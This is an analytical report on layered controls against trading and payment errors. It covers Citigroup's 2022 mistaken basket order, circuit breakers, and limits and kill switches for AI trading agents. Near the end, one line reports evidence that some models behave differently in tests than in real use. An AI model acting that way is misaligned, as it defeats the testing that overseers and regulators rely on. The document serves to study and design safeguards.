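Several imperfect controls can be strong together if they don't fail for the same reason. Suppose three checks each miss one error in ten. If their failures are independent, one error in 1,000 gets past all three. But if a data fault disables two of them on 5% of days, one error in ten gets through on those days, and the overall rate rises to about six in 1,000.

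### Citigroup's order of 2 May 2022

Missing data contributed in the same way to a mistaken order at Citigroup's London trading firm. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes each step that followed.

The order screen had one field for the value of the sale and another for the quantity, in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the entry created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

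The trader then checked one figure on the screen, the basket's value at a reference price. The data feed for that price was down, so the program used −1 instead. It multiplied 58 million by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was what the trader expected for a sale. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

At 8:56 a.m. a box appeared with 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 came from hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest came from soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss. One soft block applied to any basket worth more than $100 million, but its warning didn't show the basket's value because market data was missing. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings with one click, without scrolling through them.

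A final confirmation box then gave the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
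| They stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

(The values are rounded and don't add up exactly to $444 billion.)

The orders that got through went to a program that spreads sales over the day. This pacing was probably the main reason Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest at 9:10. Those sales were 0.3% of the mistaken basket but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about 3.4 cents per dollar of shares sold, roughly half Knight's rate.

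Live monitoring did not stop the sale. The team that normally watched these orders had scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the mistake. The trading system sent that desk 284 alerts about very large orders within six seconds, but nobody acted on them. The desk phoned colleagues and checked news services to learn why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

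The trader caught the error at 9:07 through a form of reconciliation, by checking a separate risk system. They expected the client's trade to have left the desk with about $1.1 billion of exposure to rising prices, but the system showed $800 million of exposure to falling prices, and the figure was growing quickly. Cancelling the orders took several attempts and about three and a half minutes.

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The PRA's fine was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised it on the case.

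Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the value of a whole basket. The New York desk had used one since 2013, and the FCA concluded that such a block would have prevented the accident in London. London's hard blocks applied to each stock separately, with a value limit of $2 billion. The intended sale averaged about $166,000 per stock, so an order could be 12,000 times too large before this limit stopped it.

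Under another limit, the trading system suspended orders in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from a sensible 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and never reviewed the change. At 15%, the system suspended orders in only eight stocks.

Within two weeks, Citigroup restored the 5% threshold and cut the limit for each stock to $250 million. It also added hard blocks on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume and on baskets above $4 billion. These would stop a repeat of the mistake, but smaller mistakes could still pass. A mistaken basket of $3.9 billion would be 67 times the intended sale and nearly three times what Citigroup actually sold. Spread over 349 stocks, it would average $11 million each, far below the new limit for each stock.

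A limit set relative to the client's trade would be tighter. The whole trade was worth about $1.1 billion, so a program with such a limit would have rejected a hedge of $3.9 billion as well as one of $444 billion. Traders sometimes hedge several clients' trades together, which makes the comparison harder, but a desk could still compare the basket with its total exposure.

The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each of its systems separately and never following an order through all of them. Sending an absurd order through the whole chain with the price feed switched off could have exposed the weakness before it cost anything. The PRA had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018, and Citigroup's own auditors had found weaknesses too.

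### What regulators found at other firms

The accident led ESMA and national regulators to review pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024. They found that most firms had built these controls into their trading, but that practices differed widely and were "not always robust". The 2026 briefing tries to close the gaps. It says a block isn't hard if a trader or trading desk can override it, and that traders shouldn't be able to get round a hard block by splitting the order. It also asks firms to count how often each control triggers. The counts are useful because a limit that never blocks anything may be too high, and one that blocks valid orders every hour encourages people to look for ways round it.

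In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and at many of them an order that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm's servers. The weaknesses were mostly in testing, record-keeping and staff knowledge. Some firms tested their programs against too few market conditions. Others hadn't recorded who was responsible for a control, or had compliance staff who didn't understand how the controls worked. Some firms that used other companies' algorithms knew little about how they were developed.

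These weaknesses matter because limits need maintenance. Citigroup's price threshold became ineffective when nobody reviewed it, even though the software worked as designed. The FCA's positive finding also deserves some caution because it relied on the firms' self-assessments, documents, data and meetings, which are better evidence that a control exists than that it would work when something goes wrong. The FCA obtained formal commitments from two of the ten firms to make improvements, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

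### Do people read what they approve?

A common objection to human approval is that people agree to a machine's proposals without reading them. Reed and colleagues think firms should counter this with training and better procedures, but screen design may matter more. The law firm Linklaters suggests in *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design* that Citigroup's warning box may have led traders to dismiss warnings over time. If a trader sees dozens of harmless warnings a day, ignoring them saves time and almost never causes trouble, so it becomes a habit.

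Medicine has better data than finance on how often people override warnings. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computer warnings about drug safety. Many of the overrides were correct, because the warnings didn't apply to the patient. But doctors who are usually right to ignore warnings will find it harder to notice an important one.

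Defenders of approval reply that firms should require it only for actions that are rare, large or irreversible. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a day and only the ten above $5,000 need approval. A manager with two hours to review them can spend 12 minutes on each. A daily cap of, say, $20,000 on the combined smaller payments limits what the agent can lose each day without a person reviewing the payments.

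This is a much better use of people's attention, but it isn't enough. Citigroup's final confirmation box showed the right total for an enormous sale, yet the trader approved it. Three people approved Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders in 2020, and that payment was also rare, large and hard to reverse.

At Citigroup, the person who had just made the mistake also confirmed the order. In the Revlon case, all three approvers misunderstood the same setting in the payment software, so the second and third approvals added little protection. An approval is more likely to catch a mistake if a different person gives it and if the screen shows the result in plain terms, such as "this will send $900 million of the bank's own money to outside lenders".

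The approver should also have to do more than click. ESMA recommends soft blocks that require active input, such as re-entering the order's details. That could still fail, because Citigroup's trader might simply have typed 58 million into the quantity field again. Asking how many dollars of shares the trader wanted to sell would have been better, because the program could then have compared the answer, $58 million, with its own total of $444 billion.

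Approval also takes time, and a firm may lose money while an urgent trade waits. Approval therefore suits house purchases and supplier contracts better than market-making, where firms have to rely almost entirely on automatic limits.

### Safeguards for language-model agents

Retail brokers offer customers simplified versions of these controls for their agents. According to the Finder review carried by Boston 25 News, Coinbase lets customers limit the money available to an agent, the assets it can trade and the size of each trade. Robinhood sends a notification after each trade and lets customers disconnect an agent at any time. Public requires customers to approve each agent before it starts, and SoFi's partner Composer lets customers test their trading rules on past prices.

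A cap on the size of each trade gives less protection if the number of trades is unlimited. Suppose an agent has $1,000 and can spend at most $100 per trade, and each trade costs 0.5% in fees. A faulty agent that repeatedly bought and sold, making 1,000 trades of $100, would pay $500 in fees, half the account, even if prices never moved. Notifications wouldn't help much if this happened overnight and nobody saw them until morning.

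Finder says none of these safeguards would have stopped the trading bot Lobstar Wilde from giving away its tokens, because the bot wasn't a customer of these platforms. A similar control in the bot's wallet would probably have worked, though. The intended transfer was worth about $300, so a $500 transfer limit would have blocked the mistake, provided the wallet valued the tokens correctly.

Payment companies are developing authorisations that set limits for one purchase or one agent. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. Under it, a customer who is present for the purchase digitally signs for a specific basket of goods at an exact price, while a customer who will be away signs conditions in advance, such as running shoes for no more than $120, bought by Friday. The shop and the payment companies can then compare the agent's purchase with what the customer signed.

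Visa and Mastercard announced their schemes, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, in April 2025. Both replace the customer's card number with a token, a substitute number tied to a particular agent. The customer can set limits on the token's use, and the card network can cancel it without cancelling the card. Giving an agent a token is much safer than giving it a bank password.

Gong calls the general approach "bounded autonomy" and argues that good limits make agents more useful, because people can safely delegate more to them. A signed authorisation also gives banks a record of the customer's instruction, which they lack when an agent just logs in. With that record, both sides of a dispute could see whether the agent had exceeded its limits.

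These schemes do less to prevent mistakes within the limits. An agent could buy the wrong running shoes for $119, and the payment would pass every check. The signature may also be weak evidence of what the customer wanted. If the agent misunderstands a spoken request when turning it into a formal authorisation, a customer who signs without reading approves the mistake. This is the same weakness as in routine approval, but it occurs at an earlier stage, and the signature makes the mistake harder to dispute.

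There is very little independent evidence that any of these products prevents accidents. Finder compared the brokers' published terms and features but didn't test them. No independent study appears to have measured how many mistaken payments the schemes from Google, Visa and Mastercard block, or how many valid ones they refuse. Researchers could do such a study fairly simply by giving the same agents the same shopping tasks with and without signed limits, then counting the wrong purchases and the money lost.

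The indirect evidence is stronger for caps than for the other safeguards. A fixed spending limit clearly cut costs for two of the language models that played the beer game. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped more than half of the mistaken basket, while its soft warnings stopped none.

A limit's reliability also depends on which system enforces it. RepricerExpress had minimum prices, but the faulty program that set prices was also supposed to enforce the minimums. If a bank rejects all payments above $500, that limit works even when a customer's agent badly misinterprets its instructions, as long as the agent can't change the limit.

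## Trading halts, cancelled trades and other market-wide safeguards

A firm's controls check only its own orders. Suppose 200 firms each allow their trading agent to sell at most $20 million of shares a minute. If every agent sells $15 million in the same minute, none reaches its limit, but together they sell $3 billion. That is more than all the buy orders waiting in the E-mini futures market shortly before the flash crash of May 2010. Cutting each limit to $5 million would cap the total at $1 billion, but it would also block a single, harmless $15 million sale on a quiet day. The amount one firm can safely sell depends on what the others are selling, which it doesn't know.

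The Bank of England's April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* says that controls inside banks and insurers can help reduce the risks of using AI in their core decisions. But in a market, a firm's own controls can add to the danger, as in 2010, when automatic pauses protected the firms that used them but left fewer buyers for everyone else. An exchange is better placed to act than any one firm because it receives orders from all the firms that trade on it.

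### Circuit breakers and price bands

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when prices move too far too fast. US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. The current version, in force since 2013, compares the S&P 500 share index with its previous close:

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
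| 13% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading stops for the day | Trading stops for the day |

If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, the thresholds today are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. The halts cover shares, options and share-index futures together.

The 2010 crash didn't trigger the trading-halt rule then in force. The rule's lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and even a fall that large would not have stopped trading after 2:30 p.m. The S&P 500 was down about 8.6% at its lowest point, so today's rule would have stopped trading.

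Price bands do a similar job for single shares. For a large company's share priced above $3, the band normally runs from 5% below to 5% above the average price of the last five minutes. Smaller companies' shares have a 10% band, and cheaper shares have wider ones.

Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $40, so nobody can trade them below $38 or above $42. A faulty program starts selling and uses up every buy order down to $38. It then tries to sell at $37, but the exchange can't allow a trade at that price and typically offers the shares at $38 instead. Trading continues if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares offered at $38 or the seller cancels the order. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the shares pauses trading on every US exchange for five minutes. An auction then restarts trading by matching the waiting orders at a single price.

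With such a band, nobody could have sold Accenture shares for one cent in 2010. The band also improves on a rule that exchanges introduced in June 2010, which paused trading in a share after its price had moved 10%. A single mistaken trade could trigger that pause, and one did the first time the rule was used, in shares of the Washington Post Company.

The band moves with the average, so it stops fast falls but not slow ones. A share losing 1% a minute would typically trade only 3% or 4% below its recent average, so it could fall 26% in half an hour without reaching the band's lower limit.

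### How halts have worked in practice

A halt gives people time to find out why prices are falling and to bring in money if shares look cheap. Suppose a 1% fall starts a feedback loop in which each fall causes another 0.9 times as large. Without a halt, the index would lose 10% in total. The circuit breaker stops trading after the 12th fall, when the index is down about 7.2%. If enough buyers arrive during the halt to cut the ratio to 0.5, the index will lose only about another 0.3%. If the halt frightens buyers away, the ratio could rise and the index could fall to the 13% threshold.

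The 7% circuit breaker stopped US trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. On three of those days the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped, including a 12% loss on 16 March, but its loss never reached 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, but its members were judging a system they had designed and operated. Four halts also can't show how prices would have moved without them, especially when the bad news was real.

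Price bands caused serious trouble on 24 August 2015, when share prices fell steeply at the open and the bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares and trades like a single share. Its price normally stays close to the value of the basket because arbitrageurs buy the fund when it is cheaper than the basket and sell the shares it holds.

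The pauses, along with late openings in many shares, interfered with this trade. Suppose a tenth of a $100 fund is in shares that aren't trading, and those shares may have lost between 0% and 30% of their value. The fund could then be worth anywhere from $97 to $100, even if its other shares haven't moved. An arbitrageur also can't sell the paused shares to hedge a purchase of the fund. Many arbitrageurs therefore offered very low prices or stopped trading. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about a quarter, while the index was down only about 5%.

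Exchanges later changed how shares reopen after a pause. Trading now stays halted until an auction sets a price, and the range of acceptable prices widens in steps if there are too few buyers. This addresses the repeated pauses in one share or fund, but an arbitrageur still can't precisely value a basket when parts of it aren't trading.

Halts may also encourage the selling they are supposed to interrupt. In the "magnet effect", traders who expect a halt hurry to sell before it starts, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz reported signs of this in a 2004 study of the New York Stock Exchange on 27 October 1997, when prices fell to the next threshold within half an hour of trading resuming after a halt.

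In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and for the rest of the day after a 7% move. On 7 January the market fell 5%, reopened and reached the 7% threshold within a couple of minutes. The thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell at once, before the second. Regulators suspended the rule the next day, after only four trading days in use.

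In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues show in a mathematical model that a circuit breaker can lower prices, raise volatility and make the market more likely to reach the threshold that triggers a halt. In a 1994 study of halts in single shares, Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin found that trading volume on the first full day after a halt was 230% higher than after similar price moves without one, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. But exchanges often halted those shares because of company news, which could have caused much of the extra trading.

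The evidence supports market-wide halts with widely spaced thresholds more than many separate pauses. But most of it concerns trading by people and fixed-rule programs, and language-model agents might strengthen the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as a halt approaches. An agent told to reduce its holdings by the end of the day could look up the rules, notice that the index is down 6% and close to the threshold for a halt, and sell before trading stops. Nobody appears to have measured how often agents would do this.

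### Cancelling trades after a crash

On the evening of 6 May 2010, US exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3 p.m. at prices at least 60% above or below those just before that period. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds.

Suppose someone sold 1,000 shares at $15 during the crash, and the price was $40 both before and afterwards. Cancelling the trade returned the shares, leaving the seller $25,000 better off than if it had stood. If the buyer had already resold the shares for $30, that sale stood, because $30 was only 25% below $40. The buyer then had to buy 1,000 replacement shares at $40 to deliver them, which turned a $15,000 profit into a $10,000 loss, so the seller's $25,000 gain came from the buyer.

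Sales at slightly better prices stood. Someone who sold 1,000 shares at $16.50 could not have the trade cancelled, because the price was less than 60% below the earlier one, and lost $23,500.

The exchanges chose the 60% cut-off after the trades. A firm that bought during the crash couldn't know which of its purchases would stand, so it had a reason not to buy when buyers were most needed. In September 2010 the SEC approved fixed thresholds for cancelling trades. The threshold for a single stock is between 3% and 10%, depending on its price, and the threshold for an event affecting more than 20 stocks is 30%. The exchange applied the 30% threshold to Knight Capital's mistaken trades in 2012, which is why it cancelled trades in only six stocks.

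Cancelling trades works best for obvious errors, and exchanges have to do it quickly, before buyers resell. It can't repair a whole crash, because prices that were wrong by 20% or 50% also affect thousands of later decisions. Price bands avoid most disputes over cancellations by blocking extreme trades.

### What the Bank of England is considering

In June 2026 Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, asked whether markets need a safeguard, modelled on a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would restrict or halt all trading if malfunctioning AI models set off a crash. She raised this as a research question and did not propose a rule.

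The Bank could study it in Project Logos, its simulated market with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, by repeating the same crash with no halt, a five-minute halt and a 15-minute halt.

Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. For example, an agent might have to keep its sales each minute below 2% of the buy orders waiting in the market. In the E-mini in 2010, that limit would have fallen from $53 million to about $1.2 million as buyers withdrew. The actual sell program instead traded faster as volume rose. A firm would be reluctant to adopt such a limit alone, because its competitors would sell first and leave it with a worse price, so regulators would probably have to impose it on everyone.

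Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. The Bank rejected that description in an April letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026).

The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, returned to the subject on 30 September. The headline of Popowicz (2026), *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, is more specific than Bailey's published words. According to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*, he wrote that "understanding, testing and establishing credible points of intervention must come first" and that formal regulation might follow. He also stressed testing as a defence against cyber threats. A "point of intervention" could mean shutting down a model, cutting off one agent's access to a market or stopping all trading, and these would have very different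 effects.

### Who would stop what

An official would usually be too slow to trigger a stop, since the last drop in the E-mini in 2010 took about half a second. An automatic price trigger would be fast enough, but the US circuit breakers already work this way, whatever the cause of the fall. Such a rule would be a bigger change in Britain, because the London Stock Exchange interrupts trading one share at a time and has no equivalent of the US 7% halt. The Bank would also need the cooperation of the exchanges and the FCA, which supervises them.

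A trigger designed for AI would add to existing safeguards only if it detected problems before prices had fallen far, and it would then raise false alarms. US exchanges are open for about 98,000 minutes a year, so a detector that gave a false alarm in one minute out of 10,000 would stop the market by mistake about ten times a year. If agents caused a real crash once every five years, and the detector caught every one, about 49 of every 50 stops would be mistakes.

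Identifying the agents would be harder than detecting a price fall. British and EU rules require firms to label orders with the algorithm responsible, but the label doesn't show which language model, if any, chose the trade. A person may place an order on an agent's advice, or an agent may write a fixed-rule program that does the trading. A stop that applied only to "AI orders" would miss both cases, and firms could avoid it by having an employee submit the orders.

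Stopping only the agents could also make a crash worse, because their offers to buy would disappear while other traders kept selling. Halting everyone avoids this problem and doesn't require deciding which traders count as AI.

A stop cancels orders, but firms keep the positions they already hold. A bank that has sold its clients insurance against falling prices may need to limit its own losses by selling more futures as the market falls. If it needs $200 million of protection but has only $150 million when trading halts, a further 5% fall costs it $2.5 million. A fund may also owe a clearing house money that afternoon and be unable to sell shares to pay it. Regulators would therefore have to stop related markets together and decide what happens to payments due during the halt. They would also have to let firms cancel old orders before trading resumes, so that agents don't all restart with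 instructions based on outdated prices.

Trading halts are harder to apply across national borders. Early on 7 October 2016, the pound fell about 9% against the dollar within minutes. The CME futures exchange paused trading in pound futures, but banks kept trading the currency directly. A central bank inquiry published by the Bank for International Settlements found that the pause may have contributed to the fall, because some firms relied on futures prices and stopped trading when those prices disappeared. A British halt on AI trading could have the same effect if the same shares or currencies kept trading in New York.

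Shutting down the agents themselves would require even more cooperation. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, points out that agents can run across several platforms and countries, often with no single physical "off-switch". An exchange can refuse their orders wherever they run, so it is a more practical place to stop their trading than the data centre. The exception is markets with no central exchange, such as much of the trade in currencies and government bonds.

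Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that Bailey called in November for more international cooperation, especially with China, on testing AI models before and after release. Countries would find it easier to agree on shared tests than on shared authority to stop markets, since each could keep control of its own exchanges.

### Testing, registering and varying the agents

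Regulators could look for dangerous interactions between different firms' agents before a crash by testing many of them together. The Bank of England ran a similar exercise with people in 2023 and 2024. It asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to a severe market shock, then ran a second round that reflected their combined responses. Some funds had expected to borrow from banks that didn't intend to lend to them, which no firm could have found out by testing itself.

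Agents should be easier to test this way, because a regulator could run copies of them thousands of times. Firms would want to keep their strategies secret, so they would probably have to submit sealed programs to a simulator that only the regulator could examine. The results would go out of date whenever a supplier changed a model. Breeden also cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, so a good result wouldn't prove that the agents were safe together.

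Registration would help regulators choose what to test. A register could list each agent's operator, its underlying model, the markets it can reach and someone who can stop it at any hour. If agents using one model accounted for 40% of trading in a market, the regulator would know before that model failed. India's securities regulator took a step towards this in February 2025, when it required exchanges to tag retail customers' algorithmic orders with an identifier. Legal 500 reports that the FCA plans to work with AI laboratories and others on a framework that includes agent identity and delegated authority, and to extend incident reporting to significant AI near misses.

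A register wouldn't prevent a crash by itself, but regulators could use it to encourage firms to use different models. Suppose the orders of agents that share a model have a correlation of 0.2, and those of agents with different models have none. If firms moved from one model to five equally popular ones, the typical imbalance between buying and selling would fall by about 55%. If agents with different models still had a correlation of 0.1, because the models learned from similar data, it would fall by only about 23%. Some firms would also have to use a model they considered worse, and the experiments with simulated investors showed that varied choices don't always produce a better result for the group.

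Hilary Allen, an American law professor, argues in her article *Driverless Finance* that regulators shouldn't wait for proof that sophisticated algorithms can cause a financial collapse, because a collapse would cost society so much. She wants regulators to help design the algorithms while the technology is still young enough to influence. Bailey takes nearly the opposite approach, putting understanding and testing before formal regulation.

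Allen's approach makes most sense if it will be hard to get firms to change once they depend on agents, or if the first serious failure could be a disaster. Even then, regulators may know less about the technology than the firms they supervise, and could ban useful agents by mistake. Approving only a few designs could also make agents more alike, which would increase the correlation that Allen worries about. A sensible compromise would be to require registration and joint tests before agents gain broad authority to trade, without prescribing how firms build them.

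### The cost in liquidity

Market-making firms object to frequent halts because they can't sell what they hold while trading is stopped. Suppose a firm trades $10 billion of shares a year, and each halt leaves it holding a $10 million position that loses 1%. One halt a year would cost it $100,000, or a tenth of a cent for every $100 it trades. Ten false alarms a year would cost it one cent per $100. For a heavily traded share, that can be as much as the gap between the buying and selling prices, so the firm would have to widen the gap or trade less.

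Other investors would get worse prices every day, and the thinner market would be easier to push into a crash. This objection is strong against a sensitive trigger that tries to detect misbehaving AI, but much weaker against a halt after a 7% fall. Such a halt has occurred in US markets on only four days since the current thresholds took effect in 2013.
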